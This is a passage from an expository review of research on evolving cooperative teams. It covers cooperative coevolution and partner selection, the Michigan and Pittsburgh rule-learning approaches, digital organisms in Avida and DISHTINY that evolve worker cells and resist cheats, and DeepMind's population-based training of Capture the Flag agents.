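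The populations then move away from row 3. Column 3 has the best average score, and once most partners play it, row 2 takes over because it scores 6 and row 3 scores only 5. Column 2 then takes over from column 3 because it scores 7 rather than 6. The team's score thus climbs from 5 to 6 to 7, which is presumably why researchers call this the climbing game. It stops at 7 because a team at row 2 and column 2 can reach 11 only if both sides change at once, and a change by either side alone sharply lowers the score. Game theorists call such a point a Nash equilibrium. The robots that kept signalling near poison were stuck in much the same way, except that their whole team shared one genome.

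Testing candidates with a single representative, as Potter and De Jong did at first, doesn't avoid the trap. If the first representative is column 1, row 1 scores highest and the team gets 11. If it is column 2 or column 3, row 2 scores highest, column 2 is then the best match for it, and the team ends at 7. When the first representative is chosen at random, two runs in three miss the best team.

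A candidate's score is its team's score, so anything that raises the team's score also raises the candidate's. The problem is that this score depends on the candidate's current teammates, most of which are poor early in the run.

### Judging a candidate by its best partner

The obvious remedy is to score each candidate by its best result instead of its average. The rows of the climbing game then score 11, 7 and 5, so row 1 wins. Vo and colleagues describe a proof by Liviu Panait that, under this rule, two infinitely large populations converge on the best team. The proof assumes a single best team and tournament selection, in which each parent is the best of a few randomly drawn candidates.

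No real algorithm can try every candidate with every possible partner, so Panait, Tuyls and Luke proved a weaker version. If each candidate keeps its best result from N random partners, raising N can make the chance of missing the best team as small as one likes. Vo and colleagues extended this from two populations to any number.

In the climbing game, N can be small at the start. With three random partners and all columns equally common, row 1's expected best result is 6.6, compared with 5.4 for row 2 and 3.5 for row 3. Column 1 also has the highest expected best result among the columns. But if column 1 has fallen to 5% of its population, three random partners will include no copy of it 86% of the time. Row 1 then needs 45 partners, each requiring another trial, for a 90% chance of being paired with column 1 at least once.

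The rule has a second drawback in tasks where luck plays a part, as in most robot trials. A candidate's best result out of 45 then depends partly on luck, so the rule can favour erratic candidates over reliable ones.

Vo and colleagues saw the first drawback in practice when they tested an algorithm they had built on the best-of-N rule, using 1, 4 and 16 partners on an easy 100-bit problem. More partners gave somewhat better solutions after the same number of generations, but each generation took many more trials. On a harder problem, the algorithm got stuck short of the best solution even with eight partners. It reached the best solution once they slowed its updates, a change their proof doesn't strictly cover.

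Later remedies are meant to give the same benefit with less computation. One is to test candidates only with an archive of partners that are especially good at telling them apart. Vo and colleagues note that such an archive can be very small. In an abstract listed in George Mason University's *EC lab Publications (long)*, Panait and Luke suggest that agents should sometimes choose actions to help their teammates learn which combinations work, even if other actions currently bring higher rewards. In *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Colby and Tumer bias the search and adjust each agent's fitness function, because an agent's raw score depends heavily on its partners.

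Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, call the underlying idea lenience, which means ignoring low rewards that a teammate's poor choice may have caused. They modelled lenience in both cooperative coevolution and a form of reinforcement learning, and found that results depended on how lenient the agents were and hardly at all on which learning algorithm they used.

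It is less clear how many trials to use for lenience. Luke and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing partners on eight functions of 100 variables each, allowing a million trials per run and repeating each setting a hundred times. Testing with the single best partner worked well on the two easiest functions and was unimpressive on the rest. On most of the others, a simple method of their own did best. It shuffles every population, then teams up the first candidate from each, the second from each, and so on. A single trial then scores one candidate in every population, so with 100 populations of ten candidates each, a full round takes ten trials instead of a thousand. They used the saved trials to run much larger populations.

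Giving each candidate a second trial with new partners and keeping the better result helped on several of the harder functions, though the gain was rarely large. Luke and colleagues suggest that elaborate archives may not be necessary. The proofs concern what happens with enough partners and don't cover how best to use a fixed budget, so these results don't contradict them. Standard test functions also may not contain a trap as deep as the one in the climbing game.

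Shuffling looks a lot like the method that came last in the robot experiments, since both give every candidate random teammates and the team's score. Fixed roles may explain why the results differed. A shuffled goalkeeper always plays in goal and competes only with other goalkeepers, while each robot in a mixed team had to be able to fill any role. This is only a guess, because the two sets of experiments differ in so many other ways.

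Luke and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that dividing a problem among more populations usually helped, at least up to 50, even when the variables interacted strongly. They had no explanation for this. Researchers still use cooperative coevolution on problems with very many variables, and continue to debate when it helps to divide variables that depend on one another.

### Scoring rules and scoring rule sets

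The choice between scoring parts and scoring wholes is older than cooperative coevolution. Early systems that learned sets of if-then rules differed in whether they scored each rule or the whole set. A controller needs many rules like "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right" to work together, so a rule set is a team in the sense used here.

In the Michigan approach, named after the university where John Holland developed it, the whole population is a single rule set. Each rule has its own score, based on the reward the system receives when it uses the rule, and the algorithm copies high-scoring rules and drops low-scoring ones. The system can learn while it runs, because it never has to test one complete rule set against another. But the rules compete for survival even though the system needs them to work together. The algorithm keeps copying a high-scoring rule even if the population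 already holds ten near-duplicates, while a rule that the system needs only in a rare emergency may die out.

It is also hard to tell which rule earned the reward. If one rule takes a robot to the door and a second one opens it, the reward arrives after the second. Holland had each rule pass part of its reward back to the rules that acted just before it, but this form of credit assignment works poorly over long chains. Later systems in this tradition reduced the crowding by letting a rule compete mainly with rules that apply in the same situation, much like competing within a role.

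The Pittsburgh approach treats each complete rule set as one candidate. The algorithm scores and copies whole sets, with some splicing between them. It doesn't need to work out how much each rule contributed, and a rule gains nothing by crowding out others in its set. The robot experiments left out this kind of team-level selection, in which a good combination survives intact. However, fifty sets of twenty rules contain a thousand rules but yield only fifty scores per round, and an excellent rule in a bad set usually disappears with it.

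The same method works for teams of agents. Yong and Miikkulainen describe earlier experiments by Haynes and Sen, who evolved teams of predators in which each member had its own program, and treated each team's set of programs as a single candidate. These teams caught prey better than teams in which every predator ran the same program. This is some evidence that teams of different agents can beat teams of identical ones when a task rewards specialisation, provided the algorithm keeps the specialists together.

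Cooperative coevolution scores complete teams, as the Pittsburgh approach does, but copies individual parts, as the Michigan approach does, so a good part can survive even when its team scores poorly.

### Strong members and complementary members

The best individuals don't always form the best team, because they may make the same mistakes. Suppose three programs classify medical images and the team goes with the majority. If each program is right on 80% of the images but all three fail on the same ones, the team is also right on 80%. If three weaker programs are each right on only 70%, but no two fail on the same image, then at most one is wrong on any image and the majority is always right.

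An algorithm that selects each member by its own score gives the second trio no advantage. It tends to produce strong members that overlap, because they all learn the same easy cases. Selecting whole teams favours members that make errors on different cases, but it puts little pressure on any one member to be good, because its teammates can make up for its errors, so the members tend to be weak but complementary.

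*Orthogonal evolution of teams* (Soule and Komireddy, 2007) aims to produce members that are strong individually and also work well together. It presents a class of algorithms for evolving teams whose members' errors are inversely correlated, so that where one member fails, the others are more likely than usual to succeed. The population can be pictured as a grid in which each row is a team and each column holds the candidates for one position. The algorithm alternates between selecting by column and by row. It may, for instance, build a new team from strong candidates in each column, then use it to replace a team with a poor joint score. Selection therefore depends on a member's own performance when a team is built and on the team's joint score when one is replaced.

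The method needs a meaningful score for a single member, which is not available in some tasks. A classifier can be right or wrong on its own, but a predator that drives the prey towards its teammates can look useless when tested alone. Selecting predators by their individual scores would remove this behaviour, which the team needs.

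## Digital organisms that evolve into multicellular groups

In digital evolution, the candidates are small computer programs that contain the instructions for copying themselves, whereas every method so far has relied on a central program to score the candidates and copy the winners. Copying errors make some offspring differ slightly from their parents, and the programs compete for space and processor time. Those that copy themselves quickly leave more descendants, without anyone having to calculate their fitness.

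Researchers use such programs to study how cells that once reproduced alone became parts of a body. This has happened at least 25 times, according to *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*. In an animal's body, most cells work and only a few can leave descendants in the next generation, which looks like an extreme form of cooperation. Digital organisms evolved the same arrangement in experiments that let whole groups reproduce. The arrangement withstood cheats largely because each new group grew from a single cell.

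### How groups reproduce in Avida

Much of this work uses Avida, a system that dates from the 1990s. Each organism has a genome, which is a list of instructions, and a simulated processor that runs it. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* explains that any combination of Avida's instructions is a valid program, though it may do nothing useful. Random mutations therefore can't produce syntax errors, as they would in most programming languages. To reproduce, an organism copies its genome one instruction at a time and then divides. The offspring overwrites whatever occupied the spot where it lands.

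Organisms can also earn rewards, usually extra processor time, by performing logic functions on numbers. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* reports that one of these functions, AND, takes at least nine instructions in the right order, so it has to evolve over many mutations. The experimenters choose which functions to reward, so they still influence which organisms spread, even though the organisms copy themselves.

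Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, used a version in which groups also reproduce. Their world has 400 groups, each in its own plot with room for 25 members, which they call cells. Each group goes through the following cycle.

1. A single cell starts the group and copies itself until its descendants fill the plot.
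2. The cells perform nine logic functions. Each function has its own pool of resource, which receives one unit per time step and loses 1% of its contents. A cell that performs the function collects 5% of what is in the pool.
3. When the group has collected 500 units, it reproduces. The system picks one cell at random from those eligible to found a new group, and may mutate it.
4. The system clears another plot, also chosen at random, and puts the founder there.

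The pools give groups an advantage for performing a variety of functions. A group that performs only one function can't collect more than one unit per step in the long run, so it needs about 500 steps to reproduce, while a group that performs all nine could reproduce in about 56.

A group's joint total thus determines how often it reproduces, but it passes on only a single cell. This resembles team-level selection of clonal robot teams, where all ten robots shared one genome. The main difference is that the founding cell has to grow into a team, and mutations during that growth can make the members differ. A mutant cell can then outcompete the other cells in its plot, so individual-level selection continues inside each group.

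Engineers have also chosen tasks for Avida groups to compete on. In one experiment, groups evolved to elect a leader, and to elect another when the experimenters removed the first.

### Making it costly to switch tasks

In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor* (Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2012), cells lost time whenever they switched tasks. For example, if each task and each switch takes ten steps, a cell that alternates between two tasks spends half its time switching. Two specialists therefore get twice as much done as two generalists. If switching takes no time, specialists have no such advantage.

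Groups evolved to divide the work more as the cost rose. Cells coordinated their roles by sending messages, taking different jobs in different parts of the plot, and splitting a task between them.

These groups were clonal, so each cell had to determine its own role. Waibel and colleagues had not tested clonal robot teams on tasks that reward specialisation. Goldsby's results show that clones can evolve to specialise on such tasks, at least if they can exchange messages and sense their location. The results don't show whether a genetically mixed team of specialists would have done better.

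When switching tasks was heavily penalised, many cells lost the ability to perform tasks without other group members. For instance, a program that waits for a neighbour's message before starting will never start when alone. Goldsby and colleagues see this loss of independence, together with the group's new abilities, as a key part of the step from single organisms to a higher-level organism.

### Workers that stop reproducing

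Cells that divide up tasks can each still found a new group. The 2014 experiment tested whether cells would evolve to lose that ability if useful work damaged their genomes. Biologists have proposed that this happened in real organisms, because the chemistry that supplies a cell with energy also produces by-products that harm DNA.

Each time a cell performed any of the nine logic functions except the simplest, every instruction in its genome had a small chance of changing at random. The experimenters varied that chance from zero to 7.5% and ran each setting 30 times. They also let mutation add an instruction that bars a cell, and all cells descended from it in the same group, from founding new groups. No cell had this instruction at the start.

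When each use of a damaging function carried a 0.075% chance of mutating each instruction in a cell's genome, an average of 71.6% of the cells in a group ended up barred from founding a new one. These workers performed 99% of the damaging functions. Each did so about 64 times, compared with 0.6 times for a reproductive cell, which could still found a group. In a genome of 100 instructions, that would mean about five mutations in each worker and almost none in each reproductive cell, so the workers collected the resources while the genome stayed nearly intact in the cells that could pass it on.

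Few cells were barred when the work did no damage. The number barred rose with damage but fell again when the damage was very high, because cells that did the work quickly ruined themselves and evolution favoured groups that avoided it. At 7.5%, performing a function once would change seven or eight instructions out of 100.

Worker cells bar themselves from reproducing and leave no offspring groups, but the behaviour can still spread because their reproductive relatives carry the same program and pass it on. The reproductive cells don't run the part that turns a cell into a worker. Cells' behaviour depended on messages in 29 of the 30 runs and on their position in the plot in 12.

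Chase (2014), in *A Fool to Do Your Dirty Work?*, divides the process into four stages.

1. All cells can reproduce, and none does damaging work.
2. All can reproduce, and they do damaging work.
3. All can still reproduce, but only some do the damaging work.
4. The workers no longer reproduce.

The third stage already speeds the group up and leaves some cells undamaged. But if 18 of the 25 cells are workers and the system picks a founder at random, it will pick a damaged cell 72% of the time. Barring workers from being founders prevents this. In *Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution*, Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos make transmission to future generations central to their account of why bodies produce non-reproducing cells.

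Goldsby and colleagues tested whether the third stage mattered by preventing it. They assigned the damage from each piece of work to whichever reproductive cell had the least damage, so no reproductive cell could avoid damage by leaving the work to another. Only 6.4% of cells were then barred from reproducing, compared with 71.6% without this change. This is good evidence that labour was first divided among cells that could all reproduce, and that this made the division into workers and reproducers worthwhile.

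Having workers also allowed groups to do more dangerous work. In a further experiment, the functions ranged from mildly to severely damaging. When cells could bar themselves, 27 of 30 runs evolved workers, and 24 of those 27 came to perform the most damaging function. When cells could not, only 3 of 30 runs came to perform that function, and they did so about a fifth as often. But groups with workers also aged faster. Late in life, they collected resources at 18% of their youthful rate, compared with 40% for groups that could not evolve workers.

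### Why it is hard to go back

Simple groups evolve easily but tend to revert to single cells. Conlin, in *The entrenchment of multicellularity*, says this happens because living in a group greatly reduces fitness when nothing favours large groups. Multicellularity therefore lasts only if further mutations make it hard to reverse, a process biologists call entrenchment.

In *Division of labor promotes the entrenchment of multicellularity*, Conlin, Goldsby and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in digital organisms that faced the same conflict between doing work and keeping the genome intact. Groups often evolved separate workers and reproducers. Mutants that returned to single-celled life tended to be less fit than the groups they came from.

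A single cell can't separate work from reproduction. If it does the damaging work, it corrupts the genome it will pass on, and if it avoids the work, it collects little. Its multicellular ancestors had avoided that choice by dividing the labour, and their genomes had adapted to having other cells around. Cells that return to living alone are therefore at a disadvantage, though a return is still possible. This disadvantage presumably depends on the conditions that favoured division of labour, so single cells might do well again if work stopped damaging the genome.

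### What founding from one cell does to cheats

Once a group has workers, a worker can cheat if a mutation removes the instruction that bars it from founding a new group. The cell still does damaging work, but its chance of leaving an offspring group rises from zero to about the same as a reproductive cell's. This harms the next generation, because a group that grows from this cell starts with a damaged genome and can't protect its own reproductive cells.

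Goldsby and colleagues tested this by turning some cells in evolved groups into such cheats. The cheats at first became more common because they had an advantage inside mixed groups, but they later died out because the groups they founded did worse.

The pot game helps show why the founding rule matters so much. Team A has three contributors and one cheat and earns 7 points, while team B has one contributor and three cheats and earns 5. The table compares two rules for making new teams. In both, a team's chance of being a parent is proportional to its total points. Under the first rule, the trainer copies the whole parent team. Under the second, the trainer picks one member of the parent team at random and fills the new team with copies of it.

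| Round | Contributors if the trainer copies whole teams | Contributors if one member founds each team |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| 2 | 58.1% | 70.3% |
| 3 | 61.6% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 64.7% | 90.4% |
| Eventually | 75% | 100% |

The two rules do equally well in the first round. But founding each new team from one member replaces mixed teams with clonal ones. A cheat from team A can exploit three contributors only once, because its offspring team consists entirely of cheats. Teams of cheats earn 4 points while teams of contributors earn 8, so contributors double their lead each round.

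Biologists have found the same effect in a social amoeba, whose cells gather to form a multicellular body. When they bred the amoebas in groups of low relatedness, cheating mutants spread, and these mutants could destroy the body's development. At high relatedness, such mutants arose too rarely and gained too little inside each body to spread.

A multicellular body can also protect cooperation by keeping the benefits to itself. Among free-living cells, a mutant that produces no workers could live off other cells' workers. *Multicellularity makes somatic differentiation evolutionarily stable* argues that bodies stop such mutants by giving their own reproductive cells preferential access to what the workers provide. Its experiments use yeast strains engineered to differ only in whether they form bodies and whether they produce workers.

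Even when a body starts from one cell, mutation can still produce new cheats as it grows, as happens in cancer. Skocelas, Ferguson and colleagues (2022) studied such cheats in a simpler simulation in *The Evolution of Genetic Robustness for Cellular Cooperation in Early Multicellular Organisms*. Each body grows from one cell on a square grid and reproduces when the grid is full. A restrained cell copies itself only into empty squares. An unrestrained cell also overwrites its neighbours, which helps it spread but slows the body's reproduction, because each replacement cell has to start its copying cycle from the beginning. Bodies made of restrained cells reproduced up to 20% faster than those made of unrestrained cells.

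In this simulation, each body keeps a separate reproductive cell that takes no part in growth, so a cheat that arises in the body can't spread to offspring bodies. But it still slows its own body, and evolution can reduce this slowdown only by making cheats less likely to appear. A cell stays restrained as long as more than 60 of the 100 bits in its genome are ones. A body that starts with more ones than it needs can therefore go through several mutations before any of its cells becomes a cheat.

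Larger bodies involve more cell divisions and should need more spare 1s in their genomes. They evolved more up to a grid of 128 by 128 squares, but fewer beyond that size. Each extra 1 brought a smaller benefit, while mutations in the reproductive cell kept reducing the reserve. Raising the population from 200 bodies to 2,000 increased the reserve at every size but did not remove the decline. The decline disappeared only when Skocelas and colleagues modelled an infinite population with infinitely long genomes. Since those conditions are unrealistic, they infer that other factors in nature must strengthen selection for restraint. For instance, unrestrained cells would do more harm in bodies with more complex development.

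### DISHTINY: groups that nobody copies

In Avida, the experimenters wrote the rule that makes groups reproduce. The DISHTINY platform (Distributed Hierarchical Transitions in Individuality) has no such rule. Moreno and Ofria introduced it in *Toward Open-Ended Fraternal Transitions in Individuality* to study how closely related organisms become parts of a larger organism.

All cells live on one shared grid. A cell with enough resource can place a daughter cell on a neighbouring square, killing any cell already there. The daughter either joins its parent's group or starts a new group with a new label. Cells can detect whether a neighbour carries the same label. A group reproduces when one of its cells expels a daughter that then grows a group of its own.

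Groups arise partly because they help cells feed. Resource spreads outwards from a point in a diamond-shaped wave, and a cell can collect it only while active. Active cells switch on their neighbours in the same group, so activity in a group of the right size follows the wave. In one example, a group of 13 cells collects a lot of resource, a pair collects little, and a group of 29 loses resource because its outer cells spend it becoming active where the wave never arrives.

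The first experiments used simple cells whose behaviour depended on 15 numbers, and allowed small groups to form inside larger ones. In all 50 runs, the most common type of cell at the end never overwrote a member of its larger group. In 34 of them, it put at least half its resource into the larger group's shared pool. Cells could also kill themselves if they were born with a mutation, which protects the group from possible cheats. In the 41 runs where the most common type contributed to the larger group's pool, the average probability that a mutated cell would kill itself was 68%, compared with the 50% expected without selection.

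Moreno and Ofria then ran 50 populations in which groups gave cells no advantage in collecting resource and only allowed them to recognise their relatives. Cells still pooled resource and avoided overwriting their groupmates, but the probability of suicide after a mutation fell to 20%. Recognising relatives was therefore enough for some cooperation but not for this kind of self-sacrifice.

Moreno and Ofria later gave the cells full programs instead of the 15 numbers, in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System* (2021). They ran 40 populations in each of four conditions, which combined one or two levels of groups with the presence or absence of a feeding advantage for medium-sized groups. In all four, cells shared more resource with groupmates than with unrelated neighbours. Cells also reproduced less in the interior of a group, where a daughter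 would have killed a groupmate, than at its edge.

No rule set how groups reproduced, so they evolved different ways of doing it. Some budded off new groups that stayed beside the parent and cooperated with it. In others, new groups appeared at the edge and quickly replaced most of the parent, or appeared inside it and replaced it from within. This last method seems to have helped the lineage as a whole, despite displacing the parent. In all 20 contests, an organism that reproduced this way defeated a version of itself that could not.

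Cell suicide also evolved in a few populations. In the two strains with the most, it accounted for 2% and 15% of cell deaths. These strains won 18 and 20 of 20 contests against versions of themselves that could not commit suicide. They also beat versions whose cells died at random at a similar rate, so it mattered which cells died and when. Suicide worked differently in the two studies. In the later one, it was not tied to mutation, and a dying cell could leave its resource to chosen neighbours. These differences may explain why, despite the earlier finding, one of the two strains came from a condition where groups had no feeding advantage.

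Conflict persisted, mostly at the borders between groups, where cells of one group could overwrite cells of another. In the first study, cells that pooled resource mainly with their small group also gave more of it to that group's offshoots. Moreno and Ofria suspect that small groups within the same larger group competed, and suggest that cells may have held back part of their resource as insurance against mutant groupmates. Neither idea has much direct evidence. The detailed examples in the later study were chosen by searching all 160 populations for the most promising strains, and the 2022 journal version describes them as an anecdotal sampling.

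### Did the experimenters build in the result?

The Avida experimenters built group reproduction into the system's rules, so the experiments can't show how groups first began to reproduce. This supports the objection that the groups were bound to behave like organisms, at least as far as reproduction itself goes. Founding a group was also the only way a cell could leave descendants beyond its own plot, which removed much of the conflict in advance.

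But the rule alone did not produce workers that stopped reproducing. Such workers became common only when Goldsby and colleagues set conditions that made them advantageous. When work caused no damage, few cells were barred from reproducing, even though groups reproduced by the same rule. The same was true when they spread the damage across all the reproductive cells. When they instead gave the harmless function an unlimited reward, cells did not evolve to do damaging work, and again few were barred.

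DISHTINY goes further, because resource sharing and restraint evolved in it without anyone copying groups. Several of its design choices still favour groups (see the table).

| | Avida groups (2014) | DISHTINY (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Where groups live | Separate plots of 25 cells | One shared grid of 3,600 cells |
| When a group reproduces | At 500 units of resource | When a cell expels a daughter |
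| What founds a new group | One randomly chosen eligible cell | The expelled daughter |
| How a group dies | Another group's founder takes its plot | Neighbours overwrite it, and old groups lose the ability to grow and feed |
| Built-in advantage of groups | Cells' earnings count towards group reproduction | Medium-sized groups feed better in two of four conditions |

Moreno and Ofria imposed ageing on DISHTINY groups because established groups would otherwise have crowded out new ones. They admit that this is heavy-handed and in effect enforces a cycle of birth and death. However, they removed the feeding advantage in half their runs, and cooperation survived.

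Both systems also require a new group to start from one cell, so neither can show that groups would evolve this safeguard themselves. Some evidence from yeast suggests that it can arise without a designer. Moreno and Ofria describe experiments by William Ratcliff and colleagues, who selected yeast for sinking quickly in liquid. The yeast evolved snowflake-shaped clusters in which daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, and the clusters' geometry alone ensures that each new cluster descends from a single cell. Under extreme selection for sinking, separate clusters also began to stick together, using DNA and proteins released by dying cells. Free riders then appeared and cooperation between clusters collapsed, as we would expect if the larger collectives lacked the protection that a single founding cell gave each cluster.

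*Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) still uses DISHTINY's rewards for medium-sized groups and penalises oversized ones, partly to prevent any single group from taking over the population. In *Emergent Collective Reproduction via Evolving Neuronal Flocks* (2024), by contrast, simulated agents come to form groups that reproduce, even though they get no direct reward for cooperating or staying together.

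A similar objection applies to how individual programs reproduce. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) points out that most platforms either build reproduction in or start from a hand-written ancestor that can already copy itself. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), which studies how computation and cooperation evolve together in self-replicating programs, criticises standard models for treating replication as an outside update instead of an action that uses up resources. When programs must replicate themselves, there is no guarantee that they will cooperate or that the population will change as those models assume.

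Cheats have probably existed since the origin of cells. *The first major transition* (2026) simulates protocells, simple forerunners of cells, that contain genetic elements able to copy themselves. Some elements help their protocell reproduce, while parasitic ones copy themselves at its expense, and the paper argues that such parasites were inevitable. Helpful elements can still spread because protocells compete, and those with more parasites reproduce less.

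## Population-based training and the Capture the Flag agents

Population-based training runs many learning agents in parallel and now and then replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to tune the settings of a training run. In that basic form, it selects each agent by its own score. A year later, some of the same DeepMind researchers used it on agents that played Capture the Flag in teams of two, where an agent's survival depended on whether its teams won.

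### How the copying works

Training a neural network depends on settings that the training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate, which determines how far each correction moves the network's weights. An engineer can try many settings at once and keep the best run, or try them one after another and learn from each attempt, which takes much longer. Population-based training adjusts the settings while the agents learn, so it takes no longer than a single run.

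1. Between 10 and 80 agents train in parallel, each with its own randomly chosen settings.
2. After every one to ten million steps, the program ranks an agent against the others by its rewards in its last ten games.
3. If the agent is in the bottom 20%, it takes over the weights and settings of a random agent from the top 20%.
4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

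A toy problem shows why copying helps. Two learners each have to bring two numbers from 0.9 to zero, but each learner's training signal covers only one of the numbers. Working separately, each learner corrects only that number, and they end with scores of about 0.4 out of a possible 1.2. When the weaker learner copies the other's solution every four steps and then slightly changes direction, the pair reaches the maximum, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

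On a set of 3D games, the best agent averaged 106% of human performance with population-based training, compared with 93% when the same number of agents trained separately. Copying only the weights, or only the settings, helped less than copying both. However, the method is greedy. It favours the agents that score best at the moment, so it can discard one that would have done better later. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic and sometimes poor results, while 20 to 40 agents were usually enough.

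The closest thing to a team in these experiments was a pair of networks for generating images, one that made pictures and one trained to distinguish them from real ones. The program scored the pair on the quality of its pictures and copied both networks together. But the two networks trained as opponents, so the experiment provides little evidence about cooperation.

### Thirty agents with changing partners

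Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. They described the work in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), and *Science* published the work in 2019. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to theirs. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the images and points on a player's screen, the maps varied from game to game, and teammates had no separate channel for messages.

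For each game, a matchmaking program picked one agent at random, then three more, favouring those of similar estimated skill. An agent that the first agent would beat five times in six was about a seventh as likely to be picked as one of equal skill. Close games are more useful for training because agents learn little from one-sided games. The program then split the four agents at random into two teams, which lasted for only that game. Each agent played about 450,000 games.

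An agent makes 4,500 choices in a game, so the final result is little help in judging any one of them. The agents therefore learned from 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent, or a capture by a teammate. Each agent had its own reward table, w, which turned an event ρ into a reward. Reinforcement learning adjusted the agent's policy to maximise the expected sum of these rewards:

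Inner objective = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ) ]

Here E is the average over many games, t counts the agent's steps, and γ is 0.99, so a reward ten seconds away counts about a fifth as much as an immediate one. Population-based training adjusted the table w and the other settings, φ, to maximise something else:

Outer objective = P(the agent's team wins, given w and φ)

Suppose one agent's table gives a large reward for picking up the flag and almost nothing for bringing it home. The agent may earn a high score by its own table while its teams lose. If another agent's table leads to more wins, the program copies that agent and its table, even if that agent's internal rewards add up to less.

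### Telling a good agent from a lucky one

Two agents share each win, but the program copies one agent at a time. It had no lasting teams to copy, and Jaderberg and colleagues wanted agents that could play with any partner. It therefore had to estimate what each agent contributed. They used Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, and assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings:

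P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is blue's total rating minus red's.

Suppose agent X is 100 points better than all the others, and agent Y is average. Together they beat average opponents 64% of the time. If X and Y always played together, their results would be the same whether X was the strong one, Y was, or each was 50 points above average. Changing partners shows that X is the stronger agent, because X's other teams also win 64% of their games, while Y's win only 50%. Over thousands of games, good and bad luck with partners evens out.

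In mixed robot teams under team-level selection, each robot shared its score with nine teammates over only ten trials before the algorithm chose parents. A Capture the Flag agent shared its result with one partner at a time and played at least 1,000 games between changes to its settings. This difference probably explains much of why team results could identify good Capture the Flag agents but not good robots in mixed teams.

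To decide which agent to copy, the program estimated how often a team of two copies of one agent would beat two copies of another. It calculated this without playing such matches. For example, it might estimate that two copies of a strong agent would beat two average agents 76% of the time. The program then copied the stronger agent's policy, reward table and settings to the weaker one, and each copied value had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%.

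It is unclear how much weaker an agent had to be before it copied another. The preprint gives the threshold as an estimated chance of winning below 70%, but taken literally, this would make even equally good agents copy each other. IEEE Spectrum describes it as a chance of winning less than 70% of the other agent's, which means below about 41% if we ignore draws.

Adding up ratings also doesn't account for how well particular agents work together. An excellent defender may be valuable beside an attacker, but two copies of it might never capture a flag. An agent's rating reflects its average value with the partners it happened to get, so the method favours agents that do well with almost anyone, as cooperative coevolution often does, though here that was partly the aim.

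A single rating can also mispredict how a team will do against a particular opponent. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, applied a similar method to simulated two-a-side soccer and found three teams whose results formed a cycle. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. The Elo ratings ranked B highest and predicted that it would beat A 62% of the time.

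### Results against baselines and people

Agents that trained against copies of themselves, with a reward only for winning, learned almost nothing. Agents that trained the same way but received the game's standard points improved until they levelled off below strong human players. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) report in *Capture the Flag* that the full system passed the average human after about 100,000 games and strong humans after about 180,000.

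A version of the game without opponents helps separate the effects of the system's parts. In this version, two copies of the same agent captured as many flags as they could.

| Training method | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Play against copies of itself, standard points | 9 |
| Population-based training, standard points | 14 |
| Population-based training, evolved reward tables | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works at two speeds | 37 |

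Evolving the rewards helped considerably, but the new network design helped even more. The increase from 9 to 14 reflects copying and tuning as well as varied partners, so it doesn't show how much the partners alone contributed. The game's scripted bots also scored 14.

Forty people with experience of such games then played in random teams with and against the agents, without being allowed to talk. Teams of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game, on average, than teams of two agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and these mixed teams won about 5% of the time. In a survey, participants rated the agents more collaborative than the human players.

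Two professional games testers, who could talk freely, played a fixed pair of agents for longer. After twelve hours of practice, they won 25% of games on changing maps and drew 6.3%. But on one fixed complex map, they won consistently after six hours by working out the agents' usual routes, drawing maps and coordinating their runs to avoid them. This result is an important qualification because the agents did not adapt to opponents who had studied them. According to IEEE Spectrum, it appeared in a supplement rather than in the *Science* paper.

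The agents also reacted faster, trying to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans. They hit 80% of the time, against 48% for humans. When their accuracy was lowered to human levels, they won less often, but still more often than humans. In a later test, agents trained with a delay of 267 milliseconds still lost only 21% of their games against strong players and 30% against the testers, so quick reactions explain only part of their success.

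### How much the agents cooperated

Midway through training, agents often followed a teammate carrying the flag, but they later mostly stopped. Defending the home base became more common towards the end, as the evolved penalty for an opponent's capture grew. Jaderberg and colleagues think following declined because the agents had learned to complement each other. This is plausible, since two agents in the same place can't attack and defend at once, but the decline doesn't prove it.

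In The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019), the computer scientist Mark Riedl objected that the agents weren't really collaborating, because they only reacted to the game and didn't exchange messages. Jaderberg replied that an agent would sometimes wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, which made sense only if it relied on its teammates to bring the current flag home. Riedl's standard seems too strict, since people can divide up a task without talking. Still, an agent can rely on a teammate without adapting to that teammate's behavior.

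The study can't show that selection by team results suppresses cheating, because agents on a team won or lost together and so could not gain by cheating each other. The same is true in the version of the pot game where every member receives the team's total.

The internal rewards could have caused conflict between teammates. An agent rewarded heavily for its own captures and only slightly for its teammate's might learn to fight its teammate for the flag. Selection by wins should remove such rewards if they make the team lose games. But Jaderberg and colleagues plotted only three of the 13 evolved rewards over time, and none of those concerned a teammate's actions. The rewards for a teammate's successes also started out positive, so the 20% changes made during evolution could shrink them but never make them negative. Later researchers evolved rewards for social dilemmas, where players do gain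 by cheating.

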